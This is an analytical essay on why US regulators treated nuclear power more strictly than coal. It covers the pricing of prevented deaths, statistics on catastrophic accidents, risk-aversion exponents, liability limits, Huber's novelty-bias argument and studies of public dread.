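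Ash ponds at power plants had no national safety rules until the EPA issued the first ones in 2015. In December 2008, a dike failed at the Kingston plant in Tennessee and buried about 300 acres in wet ash, though nobody died at the time. The EPA's rules require an embankment to be at least 1.5 times as strong as it needs to be under normal long-term loads. A pond whose failure would probably kill people must also withstand the largest flood that engineers consider possible.

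These rules resemble how American regulators handled reactors before WASH-1400, when they required a plant to survive a list of assumed accidents but didn't calculate how likely a worse one was. That approach may be adequate for an ash pond, since the area at risk is limited and easy to map. But it sets no official limit on how often such a dam may fail, even though a dam failure, unlike a meltdown, has killed more than a hundred Americans in a day.

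### What a prevented death is worth

Beyond adequate protection, the NRC decides whether a safety improvement is worthwhile by putting a price on each person-rem that it would prevent. It now calculates the price by multiplying the value of a statistical life, which is what people would pay for small reductions in risk that add up to one death, by the risk of death per person-rem. The NRC's 2022 reassessment gives the history:

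| Year adopted | Value per person-rem | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | $1,000 | Interim choice |
| 1995 | $2,000 | $3 million × 7.3 in 10,000, rounded |
| 2022 | $5,200, in 2014 dollars | $9.0 million × 5.8 in 10,000 |

The original $1,000 per person-rem, still in the rule on routine releases, is now equivalent to $2 million per death, but it looked more generous at the time. In 1981 the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade group, equated $100 per person-rem with $1 million per life saved, which it considered typical of other safety measures. By that conversion, the NRC's $1,000 was equivalent to $10 million per life saved, ten times the typical amount.

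The gap later reversed. The EPA's standard value of a life for air-pollution rules has been $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, or about $8.7 million in 2014 dollars. The NRC kept its figure of $2,000 per person-rem for more than twenty years without adjusting for inflation, so by 2014 it valued a life at about a third of the EPA's figure. The two agencies' values have been nearly equal since 2022. Any double standard in recent decades therefore did not come from the official dollar value placed on a life.

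At $5,200 per person-rem, the test is not very demanding. The reactor accident in the earlier example had a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year and would cause 10 million person-rem, so eliminating the risk would avert an average of 100 person-rem a year. That health benefit is worth $520,000 a year, although the NRC would count avoided property damage separately.

Valuing each life at the same $9 million gives a very different result for coal. Henneman and colleagues attributed an average of about 43,000 deaths a year to coal smoke from 1999 to 2007, which puts the annual damage at about $390 billion, or roughly 20 cents per kilowatt-hour of coal power. American households were paying less than that for their electricity.

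## Does the chance of a very large accident justify stricter rules?

The chance of a very large accident is a good reason for strict rules on reactor safety, but it does little to justify tight limits on routine releases and doesn't excuse loose limits on coal smoke. American reactors would need to have a Chernobyl-scale accident about every 19 months to kill people at the rate American coal did from 1999 to 2020.

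The argument for stricter rules on reactors is that regulators should give a possible disaster more weight than its average yearly toll would suggest. Coal smoke kills at a steady rate that researchers can estimate, and a government that finds the rate too high can lower it, as the United States did after 2007. A reactor may run safely for forty years and then contaminate a region within days, drive hundreds of thousands of people from their homes and turn voters against the country's other reactors. Its past death rate is a poor guide to its danger because the worst accident may not have happened yet.

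### How often would a Chernobyl have to happen?

Leave the extra weight aside for now and count every death equally. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) publishes the output of each fuel. American reactors generated 785 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to EIA's *Total Electric Power Industry Summary Statistics, 2025 and 2024*. That is a typical year, since EIA's *Electric Power Annual 2010 Data Tables* (2011) shows between 728 and 807 terawatt-hours for every year from 1999 to 2010. If coal plants had made the same electricity at their average death rate for 1999 to 2020, 12.7 per terawatt-hour, the toll would have been

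785 × 12.7 ≈ 10,000 deaths a year

The middle projection for Chernobyl is 16,000 deaths, so one such accident every 1.6 years would make nuclear power as deadly as coal.

Coal was much cleaner by 2020, when it killed about 1,600 older Americans and generated 774 terawatt-hours, according to EIA's *Less electricity was generated by coal than nuclear in the United States* (2021). The table repeats the calculation for 2020 and other years, using 94 reactors and 16,000 deaths per accident.

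| Coal used for comparison | Deaths per terawatt-hour | Accident deaths a year to match it | One Chernobyl every | Reactor-years per Chernobyl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999–2007 | 22 | 17,000 | 11 months | 90 |
| 1999–2020 | 13 | 10,000 | 19 months | 150 |
| 2020 | 2.1 | 1,600 | 10 years | 930 |
| 2020, if coal particles are only as deadly as others | 1.0 | 780 | 20 years | 1,900 |

The world has had one accident as large as Chernobyl in roughly 15,000 reactor-years. At that rate, American reactors would have one every 160 years, and the toll would average 100 deaths a year. That is a hundredth of coal's average toll for the same amount of electricity and a sixteenth of coal's toll in 2020.

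American reactors have run for about 5,000 reactor-years without such an accident. If the true rate were one per 930 reactor-years, the chance of having had no accident would be about 0.5 percent, so the record alone is strong evidence that American reactors are less deadly than the coal plants of 2020. It is weaker evidence against the rate in the last row, because the chance of no accident at that rate would be 7 percent.

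But American reactors achieved this record under strict rules, so it can't show that the rules were unnecessary. Reactors of the Chernobyl type give a rough idea of what might happen under weaker rules. The Soviet Union built 17 of them, without Western-style containment buildings, and they have run for about 550 reactor-years with one catastrophic accident. At that rate, 94 reactors would have a catastrophic accident about every six years, killing an average of 2,700 people a year. That is about a quarter of coal's average annual toll but more than its toll in 2020.

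One accident is a poor basis for a rate, and the Soviet reactors became safer after 1986. But the calculation suggests that good design and strict operating rules could save more than 2,000 lives a year in a country with as many reactors as the United States. This is a strong argument for accident rules, even without giving disasters extra weight.

The record is also less reassuring about accidents much worse than Chernobyl. An accident that killed 160,000 people would have to happen every 16 years to make nuclear power as deadly as average coal, but only once a century to make it as deadly as coal in 2020. The American record equals about 53 years of running the present reactors, which is too short to rule out an accident that happens once a century. Regulators have to rely on fault trees and event trees for accidents this rare, despite the uncertainty the Lewis committee found in them.

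### What accident statistics add

Spencer Wheatley, Benjamin Sovacool and Didier Sornette tried to estimate the risk of very large accidents from history instead. For *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, they collected 174 nuclear accidents from 1946 to 2014 and expressed the damage from each in dollars, counting a death as $6 million. They found that accidents costing more than $20 million had become rarer since the 1970s, falling to 0.002 to 0.003 per reactor per year, or about one a year worldwide.

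The typical accident in this group also became cheaper after Three Mile Island. The median cost was $283 million before 1980 and $77 million afterwards. But the largest accidents became larger relative to the rest. For accidents since 1980, the chance that the cost exceeds a given amount falls only slowly as the amount rises:

chance that cost exceeds x = ($20 million ÷ x)^0.55

Under this formula, the chance of exceeding a cost falls by a factor of only 3.5 when the cost rises tenfold, so each tenfold step adds nearly three times as much to the expected damage as the one before. If the pattern had no upper limit, the average cost of an accident would be infinite. Real accidents have a limit, but the largest one still dominates any total, and Fukushima accounts for nearly 60 percent of all the damage in the database. "Dragon kings" are accidents even larger than the formula predicts, in which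 one failure sets off another and the damage keeps growing. The usual engineering models give very large accidents a much lower probability than this formula does, as *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* also found.

From these patterns, Wheatley and his colleagues estimated a 50 percent chance of an accident at least as costly as Chernobyl somewhere in the world within 27 years, and the same chance of one at least as costly as Fukushima within 50 years. They later expanded the database to 216 events. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette's *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* gives a longer period for an accident at least as costly as Fukushima, 60 to 150 years, with 388 reactors in operation.

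The estimates imply few deaths compared with coal, though Wheatley called the risk "extremely high" in a University of Sussex statement. That description may be fair for an industry's finances. A 50 percent chance in 27 years means one accident every 39 years on average across 388 reactors. For the 94 reactors in the United States, that becomes about one every 160 years, as in the simpler calculation above. With the revised Fukushima estimate, an American accident of that cost would occur every 360 to 890 years.

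Safety analysts object that it is unfair to compare the results of many plant studies with a history of every kind of accident, because those studies cover only normal operation or failures that begin inside the plant. This defends the studies' method, but it also means that their published figures leave out part of the risk.

They also object that the industry learns from accidents. The Windscale fire in Britain in 1957 helped establish the principle of using several barriers against a release. Three Mile Island led to control-room simulators for individual plants, and Fukushima is pushing designers towards cooling that works for long periods without mains power. The historical record therefore mixes today's reactors with ones that no longer exist. Wheatley and his colleagues answered that insurers successfully price risks from past losses even though their customers also learn, and that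 the rate of costly accidents has been roughly stable since about 1990.

The answer is convincing for ordinary accidents, which happen often enough that their rate can be estimated, but less so for the largest ones, because Chernobyl and Fukushima dominate the evidence. Accident rates also differed by up to a factor of three between regions, so a world average may not describe American plants well. A later study of near misses, *Comprehensive Empirical Assessment of Nuclear Power Risks*, attributes 95 percent of the risk to external causes and concludes that designs focused on those causes could reduce Fukushima-scale accidents to about one every 300 years. If so, regulators can do a good deal to prevent the largest accidents.

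### Giving large accidents extra weight

Engineers have proposed several ways to give a large accident more weight than its expected deaths alone would justify. F. R. Farmer, a British nuclear safety official, proposed one of the first in 1967. His graph showed the size of a release along the bottom, in curies of radioactive iodine, and its frequency up the side. He drew a sloping line across the graph, and any accident above the line was unacceptable.

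Farmer drew most of the line so that a release ten times as large had to be about 30 times as rare. A less steep line, requiring such a release to be only ten times as rare, would have represented the same expected release per year at every point.

In *Critical views on the application of some methods for evaluating accident probabilities*, Beninson and Lindell warned that people sometimes confuse a line like this, which marks the boundary of acceptable risk, with a probability density. A probability density describes how a plant's total accident probability is spread over releases of different sizes. A plant with fifty possible accidents, each just below the line, could still be far more dangerous than a plant with only one such accident.

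Okrent (1975) set out the mathematics. If g(c) is the density of releases of size c, the expected release per year is the integral of c × g(c) over all sizes. Applying this to Farmer's slope shows how much the reading matters. Suppose that releases range from 1,000 to 1 million curies, and compare two readings of the same line:

- If the line gives the frequency of all releases of size c or larger, releases above 100,000 curies make up 7 percent of the expected total.
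- If the line gives the density g(c), they make up 71 percent.

So a line that appears to restrain the largest accidents could still allow them to dominate the risk.

Frequency-number curves show how often accidents kill at least a given number of people. Rasmussen's team used them to compare reactors with dams and aircraft, and regulators can draw a limit on the same graph. In Dutch guidelines for hazardous chemical sites, the permitted frequency falls a hundredfold when the number of deaths rises tenfold. The guidelines allow an accident that kills 10 or more people once in 100,000 years, but one that kills 100 or more only once in 10 million years.

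These graphs leave out deaths from coal smoke, however many there are, because no single accident causes them, so a regulator who relied on the graphs would miss the larger problem.

A third method gives each accident a social cost of N^α, where N is the number of people it kills. If α is 1, every death counts equally. If α is above 1, the cost grows faster than the number of deaths. With α at 1.2, an accident that kills 16,000 people counts as

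16,000^1.2 ≈ 110,000 separate deaths

That makes a Chernobyl count for about seven times its death toll. Coal's deaths happen separately, so they still count once each. The break-even interval rises from 19 months to 11 years for average coal, and from 10 years to 68 years for coal in 2020. At the historical rate, the American reactors would have one Chernobyl every 160 years, so nuclear power still does better than coal in both cases.

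Nuclear power would be as bad as coal in 2020 if α were about 1.3, and as bad as average coal if α were nearly 1.5. At the higher value, the accident would count as 1.6 million separate deaths.

### Should a death count for more in a large accident?

The simplest objection to a high α is that a person who dies alone loses as much as one who dies in a disaster. With α at 1.2, a government would let 100,000 people die separately to prevent an accident that would kill 16,000, which would be hard to justify to the families of the 100,000.

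Aversion to large accidents can also conflict with fairness. Suppose a government can choose between a policy that is certain to kill one particular person and a policy that gives that person and one other each an independent 50 percent chance of dying. Both policies cause one expected death. Most people would probably think the second is fairer because it shares the risk, but it has a 25 percent chance of killing both people. Anyone with α above 1 must therefore prefer the first policy, unless they give fairness separate weight.

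People who favor giving large accidents extra weight can reply that a disaster does more harm than the same number of separate deaths. It can overwhelm hospitals, wipe out whole families and leave a town without the people who ran it. These harms are real, but a regulator can count them directly, and many depend on people dying in the same place at about the same time.

Apart from about 30 early deaths, almost all of Chernobyl's projected deaths are from cancers scattered across Europe over many decades, much like deaths from coal smoke. If the exponent α of 1.2 is applied only to the early deaths, they count as about 59, and the total rises from 16,000 to only 16,029.

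Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff raised a different objection in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984). They argued from empirical studies that there was "insufficient justification for using any function of N fatalities" to model an accident's effect on society. People treat an accident partly as a signal of future trouble, so its effect depends on what they think it reveals. A train crash that kills many people may change little because everyone already understands trains, while a small accident in an unfamiliar technology may lead to new rules, closed plants and years of mistrust.

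A formula that raises an accident's death toll to a power α could not have predicted how Three Mile Island affected the nuclear industry. Nobody died at the time, and zero raised to any positive power is still zero. Slovic and colleagues wanted analysts to model the likely consequences of an accident instead of applying a formula to the death toll. That approach is better, but regulators would have to decide how far to defer to public reactions that may be mistaken.

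### Evacuation, land and money

Modelling an accident's consequences includes harms that death counts miss. Chernobyl eventually forced about 350,000 people to move. The authorities closed the land within 30 kilometres of the plant, and most of it is still closed. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) cites media reports that Fukushima caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public.

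The NRC's current price for radiation exposure is based on a value of $9 million per life. At that value, the 10,000 coal deaths a year in the first calculation amount to $90 billion. American reactors would have to cause a Fukushima every year to do as much damage as average coal. At coal's 2020 death rate, generating the same electricity would cause deaths worth about $15 billion a year, which reactors would match with one Fukushima every six years.

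The $90 billion excludes much of the cost of cleaning up the plant and all the cost of shutting down other reactors, as Japan did. It also captures little of the harm of losing a home town. But even if an accident cost $500 billion, it would have to happen about every 34 years to match the harm from coal in 2020. Wheatley and his colleagues' revised estimate was that an accident as costly as Fukushima would happen in America once every 360 to 890 years.

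The possibility of such costs has shaped nuclear law since 1957, when Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act to limit the industry's liability. The act provides compensation in two layers:

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Primary | Insurers of the site where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Secondary | Owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme, up to $158 million for each reactor | $15.0 billion |
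| Surcharge | The same owners, up to 5 percent more | About $0.75 billion |

About $16.3 billion is available for an accident at one reactor. Owners pay no more than $24.7 million per reactor each year, so victims could wait more than six years for the full amount. If damages exceed the limit, Congress must decide whether further relief is required, according to the NRC. The largest payout so far, for Three Mile Island, was about $71 million in current dollars, well within the first layer of coverage.

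Critics call the limit a subsidy because owners don't pay the full cost of the worst accidents. If an accident at one reactor caused $90 billion of damage, about $74 billion would exceed the limit. (For an accident at three reactors, like Fukushima, the limit would be $47.8 billion.) Spread over 360 to 890 years, $74 billion is $80 million to $210 million a year, or at most 0.03 cents per kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity. The true subsidy could be larger, because private insurers would charge extra for such an uncertain risk and because accidents could cost far more than Fukushima.

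Even a small subsidy weakens the owners' incentive to prevent the largest accidents, since they would not bear most of the cost. This is a good reason for the government to regulate the risk of those accidents directly, but it applies at least as strongly to coal. Smoke victims' families generally can't sue, because nobody can show which plant's smoke killed a particular person. At $9 million per life, these uncompensated deaths cost an average of about 11 cents per kilowatt-hour of coal power from 1999 to 2020, and about 2 cents in 2020.

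The liability limit has not removed investors' fears. In March 2026, Japan agreed to help pay for a $40 billion project to build small reactors in Tennessee and Alabama. The details were still unsettled in July because Japanese lenders feared being held liable for a meltdown, according to nuclear-news' *US and Japan clash over meltdown liability in $40bn nuclear power deal* (2026), which reposted a Financial Times report. American officials had promised that the lenders would bear no liability, but had not put this in a legal document.

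### Coal's own catastrophic tail

Coal could also contribute to a catastrophe through climate change. A coal plant emits about a tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so replacing America's nuclear output with coal would add nearly 800 million tonnes a year, or about 31 billion tonnes over 40 years. At the usual central estimate of 0.45°C of warming per trillion tonnes, that would warm the world by about 0.014°C.

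That sounds small, but it would affect the whole world for centuries. Scientists still can't rule out that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually cause 5°C of warming, enough to threaten food supplies and coastal cities in many countries at once. Any argument for giving rare disasters extra weight therefore applies to these outcomes too.

No single coal plant could cause catastrophic warming, which may be why regulators took so long to consider it in rules for individual plants. The early regulators had some excuse, because they wrote the first smoke and reactor rules before a National Academy of Sciences panel estimated in 1979 that a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide would cause 1.5°C to 4.5°C of warming. Since then, it has been hard to argue that nuclear power carries a risk of catastrophe and coal does not.

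### Which rules the accident argument supports

The possibility of a very large accident supports rules that make one less likely or less harmful, such as requirements for back-up cooling, strong containment buildings and emergency plans, and limits on building reactors near cities. But that possibility doesn't show how much to spend on these measures, since even a serious risk can be too expensive to reduce further.

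The argument from very large accidents hardly applies to routine releases. Releases from the Oak Ridge model reactor imply one death in about 150 years, and they cannot add up to a disaster however long the reactor runs normally. Trapping a little more xenon does not prevent a meltdown. A sudden increase in radioactive gas can indicate damaged fuel, so regulators have good reason to monitor releases, but they could do so without a design guide of 5 mrem a year.

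The chance of a very large accident also doesn't explain why the government tolerated so much coal smoke. A regulator can reduce a steady, predictable harm while guarding against a rare one, and the benefits of reducing coal smoke were large. The scrubbers at the Keystone plant alone prevented about 560 deaths a year. That is more than five times the average number of deaths per year that all 94 American reactors would cause if they had Chernobyl-sized accidents at the world's historical rate.

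## Were the rules stricter because nuclear power was new?

Newness partly explains the gap, but it explains the leniency towards old coal plants better than the strictness towards reactors. American law often regulates new sources of risk more strictly than old ones, and it did so with new coal plants compared with old ones as well as with nuclear power compared with coal. But other new energy sources met little resistance, and regulators kept tightening the rules on reactors as the technology aged.

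Peter Huber's *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation* (1983) made the best-known case that risk regulation has a novelty bias, treating a risk more strictly because it is new. Huber, who had trained as an engineer and a lawyer and was then a Supreme Court clerk, was writing about federal safety law in general, with coal and nuclear power as one example among many.

### Standard setting and screening

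Huber described two ways to regulate a risk. Under standard setting, a company operates as it chooses until an agency tells it to change something. Under screening, it must get permission before it starts. He observed that Congress mostly used standard setting for old risks and screening for new ones. Car makers and existing coal plants had to meet standards, while aircraft makers needed approval for each design and every nuclear plant needed a licence.

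The burden of proof depends on the procedure. In 1980 the Supreme Court threw out a workplace limit on benzene, a solvent that causes cancer, because the Occupational Safety and Health Administration had not shown that the limit would reduce a "significant risk". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission doesn't have to show such a risk to refuse a licence, because the company has to prove that its plant is safe. Often nobody can prove a risk either acceptable or unacceptable, and then an existing activity continues while a new one that needs a licence never starts.

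Delay also favours existing plants over new ones. A company waiting for a licence pays interest on a plant that earns nothing, while the owner of an existing plant avoids the cost of complying with a new standard until regulators set it. Huber remarked that an owner with a good lawyer may put off that cost "forever".

Screening also makes the applicant pay for the evidence. If the tests for a new pesticide cost $20 million and the maker expects to earn only $19 million from it, the maker won't submit it, however safe it is. Huber thought this pushed companies towards large products, because licensing one 1,000-megawatt reactor costs less than licensing two of 500 megawatts. If he was right, screening may have made the worst possible accident worse, since a larger reactor contains more radioactive material. But builders had other reasons to prefer large reactors, including lower construction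 costs per megawatt.

Huber thought the most important difference was how the law itself treated cost. Standard-setting laws nearly always limit what an agency can make an industry spend. In 1981 the Supreme Court approved an OSHA limit on cotton dust that the agency expected to leave 15 percent of textile workers with byssinosis, a lung disease, because a stricter limit would have threatened the industry. By contrast, Huber thought the NRC did not have to consider the economic effects of withholding a licence from the Diablo Canyon plant in California, and might not have been allowed to.

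This part of the argument fits electricity badly. The NRC's guide on routine releases includes a cost test, while the Clean Air Act was stricter on paper. In 1980 a federal appeals court held that the EPA could not consider cost at all when it set national limits on pollutants in outdoor air. Old coal plants benefited more from the burden of proof and from delay, because their owners could contest each demand a state made of a particular plant.

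### Why Congress would favour old risks

Huber's own explanation was that Congress believes it is cheaper to keep out a new risk than to reduce an old one. Cleaning up an existing industry costs its owners money and may deprive consumers of something they are used to, and both groups know whom to blame. When the law keeps out a new product, companies invest in something else. Consumers lose the new product's benefits but, as Huber put it, "they don't know it". He disagreed that keeping out new risks was cheaper, and pointed to patients who waited years for drugs that other countries had already approved.

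Huber gave less weight to other explanations, including the idea that regulators screen new risks because they know less about them. He replied that regulators also lack good information about old hazards such as asbestos and wood fires. The research on coal supports him. Power plants had burned coal for a century by 1978, but estimates published that year for the smoke from a single plant ranged from 0 to 450 deaths a year.

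In two sentences, Huber rejected the risk of a large accident as an explanation for why the law treats old and new sources differently. He said that rare catastrophes come from old sources "every bit as much" as from new ones. This may be true of safety law as a whole but not of reactors. In two of his main comparisons, aircraft with cars and reactors with coal plants, the technologies differ in the size of their worst accident as well as in age.

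His examples from food are more convincing because no sweetener can cause a sudden accident that kills thousands of people. The Food and Drug Administration took ten years to approve aspartame, while Congress passed a special act to keep saccharin on the market, although scientists suspected that it caused cancer. So some areas of American law were probably biased towards old products. Other evidence would be needed to show that this bias explains the rules on reactors.

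Huber also thought that strict regulation could reinforce itself. The public sees an elaborate licensing system and infers that the product must be very dangerous. People then demand stricter rules, the agency supplies them, and the stricter rules seem to confirm the danger.

### The reply from Gillette and Krier

The law professors Gillette and Krier wrote the most thorough reply, *Risk, Courts, and Agencies* (1990). They mainly answered a later article in which Huber argued that courts should defer to expert agencies. But they also questioned his premise that society controls new, complex technologies too tightly, by asking how well companies would control the risks without regulation.

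They expected companies to do it badly when harm appears late, falls on many people or is very unlikely. Suppose a company has a 1 percent chance of a $100 million loss in 20 years. The expected loss is $1 million, but a company that discounts the future at 10 percent a year would value it today at

$1 million ÷ 1.1^20 ≈ $150,000

A manager who expects to retire before then may ignore it altogether. Managers also get little credit for preventing accidents, because nobody sees the ones that didn't happen. If the damage is permanent, the company can't learn by trial and error. And if the damage would exceed everything the company owns, its owners have little reason to care by how much.

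These are good reasons to regulate reactors before an accident. They also undermine Huber's praise for the old system of lawsuits. He liked that courts act only after someone has suffered real harm, an approach that is reasonable for a faulty ladder but poor for a possible meltdown.

But the argument also applies to old risks. Coal smoke also kills years later and spreads its harm over millions of people, and no victim can identify the plant responsible. A company that ignores a distant accident will ignore distant smoke deaths for the same reasons. Gillette and Krier's strong case for strict reactor rules therefore doesn't justify loose rules for coal.

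They concluded that critics who wanted to give experts sweeping authority had "utterly failed to carry a reasonable burden of proof". That fairly answers Huber's proposal about the courts, but it doesn't explain why Congress and the agencies treated the two fuels so differently.

### Six cases that separate newness from accidents

If the rules were strict because nuclear power was new, newness should have led to strict rules even where no large accident was possible. If they were strict because a large accident was possible, old technologies that could cause one should have faced strict rules too.

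| Case | Prediction if newness matters | Prediction if large accidents matter | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| New coal plants compared with old ones | Stricter rules for new plants | Same rules | Stricter rules for new plants |
| Routine releases from reactors | Strict limits | No special limits | Strict limits |
| Large dams | Lenient rules | Strict rules | Mostly lenient rules |
| Reactors already running | Few new demands | Same demands as new reactors | Many new demands |
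| Reactor rules as experience grew | Gradual loosening | Tightening after bad news | Tightening |
| Wind and solar power | Strict rules | Lenient rules | Lenient rules |

Each explanation fits three of the six cases, so neither is enough alone.

The coal plants are the best evidence for Huber. Old and new ones burn the same fuel, and neither can cause an accident like Chernobyl. But from 1971 a new boiler could release only about 1 percent of its ash, when the average plant was releasing 8 percent. New plants of all kinds faced stricter standards and usually stood on more remote sites, according to Regulation's *Redistributing Risk* (1985). This need not be a bias, because designing a filter into a plant is usually cheaper than adding one later, and a new plant has more years to use it. A regulator who weighed costs and benefits perfectly would also demand more of new plants, though perhaps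 not an eightfold difference.

Licensing explains the limits on routine releases better than the fear of accidents, which can't explain them directly. An agency that has to approve a whole plant will look at its vents as well as its emergency pumps, whereas nobody had to approve an existing coal plant.

Dams are old, and they can kill as many people in a day as almost any other human structure. The Johnstown flood in Pennsylvania killed more than 2,000 people in 1889, and the failure of the St. Francis Dam in California killed more than 400 in 1928. California responded by putting dams under state supervision, but many other states did little. In 1972 Congress told the Army Corps of Engineers to inspect the country's dams, but the main programme of inspections didn't begin until a dam in Georgia failed in 1977 and killed 39 people. No federal agency in those years set a maximum probability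 of dam failure. The chance of a disaster was therefore not enough to produce rules like those for reactors.

Dams do differ from reactors in ways that could matter. A flood ends within days and leaves no radioactive land, and people living below a dam can see the danger. Governments also owned many of the largest dams and may have been reluctant to regulate themselves.

Huber's theory doesn't easily explain why regulators also tightened the rules for reactors already in operation. In 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to check for air leaks and started a fire that damaged control cables for the emergency cooling systems. The NRC later made older plants protect such cables, and it ordered a long list of other changes after Three Mile Island. An accident would be as harmful at an old reactor as at a new one, so the accident explanation fits these changes better.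 Licensing probably also made them easier to impose, because a company that needs a licence to operate can't easily refuse to make changes.

Unfamiliarity alone also doesn't easily explain why the rules tightened through the 1970s. Reactors had grown from about 200 megawatts in 1960 to more than 1,000 in the early 1970s. Government advisers concluded in the late 1960s that the molten core of a large reactor might break through the containment building. After disappointing small-scale tests of emergency cooling, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) adopted stricter cooling rules at the start of 1974. Regulators were therefore responding to specific reasons to think an accident could be worse than they had assumed.

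Nor could experience have reassured them much. American power reactors had run for only about 300 reactor-years by the end of 1975. If a severe accident happened once in 1,000 reactor-years, which would be an alarming rate, the chance of seeing none in that time would still be

e^(−300/1,000) ≈ 74 percent

Huber could answer that stricter rules had frightened people into demanding still stricter ones. But his theory predicts that rules would tighten whether or not regulators were responding sensibly to new evidence, so this case can't confirm it.

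Wind and solar power show that newness was not sufficient either. In their summary of the debate, Gillette and Krier noted that people condemned nuclear plants but welcomed "alternative decentralized energy sources". By contrast, large import terminals for liquefied natural gas were new to most Americans in the 1970s, and a leak could start an enormous fire. In 1977 California passed a law that confined the terminals to thinly populated places. Technologies that were both new and capable of a large accident seem to have attracted strict rules sooner than those that were only new or only dangerous.

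### Newness and dread in people's ratings

Psychologists have tried to separate the effects of newness and disaster by asking people to rate many risks. The best-known studies are by Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein. In *Rating the Risks*, they asked members of the League of Women Voters, students, members of a business and professional club, and risk experts to rank 30 activities and technologies. The League members and the students put nuclear power first. The club members put it eighth, and the experts considered it much less risky than the other groups did.

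The experts' rankings closely followed the number of deaths each activity caused in a year, but the other groups' rankings followed it only loosely. Slovic and his colleagues concluded that disaster potential explained "much or all" of the gap between nuclear power's perceived risk and its death toll. When they asked respondents about a disastrous year, almost 40 percent expected nuclear power to kill more than 10,000 people, and more than 25 percent expected at least 100,000.

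They compared these answers with the worst accident in WASH-1400, which would have killed 3,300 people. But that figure leaves out later cancer deaths. With those included, the middle projection for Chernobyl is 16,000 deaths, so it was not absurd to expect more than 10,000, though 100,000 is much harder to defend.

The same research found that two factors accounted for most of the differences in how people perceived risks. A risk scores high on "dread" if people see it as catastrophic, fatal and frightening, and high on "unknown" if they see it as new, delayed in its effects and poorly understood. Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) includes a map of 81 hazards by these two factors. Reactor accidents are near the extreme for dread and high on the unknown scale, while pollution from burning coal is much closer to the middle on both.

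So nuclear power is unusual in rating high on both scales, which means its own ratings can't show which matters more. Comparing it with other risks is more useful. Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the original study in 2013 with 75 Americans recruited online (*What makes risk acceptable?*, 2016). The table gives some of their results, and its last three columns use scales from 1 to 7.

| Risk | Perceived risk | New (1) to old (7) | Kills one at a time (1) to many at once (7) | Common (1) to dreaded (7) |
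|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 64 | 3.7 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Commercial aviation | 34 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| Railways | 35 | 6.1 | 5.1 | 2.5 |
| Electric power | 33 | 5.4 | 3.7 | 2.6 |
| Pesticides | 31 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| X-rays | 20 | 4.9 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Food colouring | 17 | 4.1 | 2.6 | 2.1 |

People rated nuclear power the newest and most dreaded of the 30 items, more than half a century after the first American plants opened. But they considered food colouring fairly new and hardly dreaded it. They dreaded commercial aviation almost as much as nuclear power, though they considered aviation much older. Across the 30 items, dread correlated at 0.68 with the potential to kill many people at once and at only about 0.2 with newness.

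Disaster potential is only part of the explanation. People thought aviation just as catastrophic as nuclear power but only about half as risky, and they were fairly calm about railways. Passengers choose to fly, whereas people rated exposure to nuclear power's risks the most involuntary of any item. Radiation alone doesn't produce the fear either, because X-rays don't provoke it even though many types of scan give a patient a far larger dose than a reactor's neighbour receives in a year.

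Gregory and Mendelsohn (1993), in *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits*, used a larger set of Slovic's data, in which 175 people had rated 84 products, technologies and activities. They used regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one characteristic while holding others constant. Taken alone, newness was associated with more dread (a standardised coefficient of 0.42). Once they included the other characteristics, the coefficient fell to 0.09, too small to distinguish from zero. The potential for catastrophe still raised dread, but it didn't raise people's overall rating of risk.

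Harm to future generations, which the usual debate between newness and accidents leaves out, had the largest effect on both ratings. It may matter a great deal for nuclear power, because nuclear waste stays radioactive for thousands of years.

All these results share a weakness that Margolis explained in *A New Account of Expert/Lay Conflicts of Risk Intuition*. A correlation can't show whether people fear a technology because it seems unfamiliar or call it unfamiliar because they fear it. Margolis noted that nuclear waste shipments still seemed novel after tens of thousands of journeys without a notable accident. In Fox-Glassman and Weber's study, people thought scientists understood the risks of nuclear power about as well as those of the average item. They may therefore have called it new partly because it made them uneasy.

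### Choosing power sources without their names

An experiment can avoid some of this difficulty. In *Limits to deployment of nuclear power for decarbonization*, Abdulla, Vaishnav and colleagues (2019) asked 1,226 Americans to design a mix of power sources that would cut carbon dioxide emissions. About half saw the name of each source, such as solar or nuclear, and the others saw only each source's risks. *Public's Dread of Nuclear Power Limits its Use*, by Dove and Clark, reports that both groups saw how many people had died in the worst accident involving each source.

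People who saw the names chose 40 percent less nuclear power for 2050 than those who didn't. Both groups had the same accident figures, so the difference must come from something else that people associate with the word "nuclear". A regulator who defended strict rules by citing the death toll of the worst accident could not justify this extra aversion the same way.

But the result isn't evidence of a novelty bias. The word may remind people of bombs, waste or pictures of Chernobyl, and some may have doubted the official death toll once they knew which technology it described. Testing for that bias would require a comparison with an unfamiliar source that has no such associations. The experiment also measured what the public wanted in 2019, when American reactors had been under strict rules for decades. Axios' *How the nuclear "dread" zone handicaps public support* (2019) said that cost was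 then a bigger obstacle to nuclear power than public fear.

### How much did public fear matter?

There is some evidence that public fear influenced rule-makers at the EPA. *The Laws of Fear* (Sunstein, 2001) describes a comparison from the late 1980s in which the public's five greatest environmental health concerns included radioactive waste and radiation from nuclear accidents. The agency's experts did not rank either one. They considered indoor radon a high risk, but the public put it near the bottom. The EPA noticed that its policies and spending seemed to follow the public's priorities rather than its experts'.

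Sunstein attributed part of such disagreements to availability, which is judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. People overestimate deaths from tornadoes and homicide, which make the news, and underestimate deaths from asthma and diabetes, which rarely do. Similarly, a meltdown is easier to picture than thousands of scattered deaths from smoke. Availability would therefore make people overreact to dramatic accidents whether the technology is new or old.

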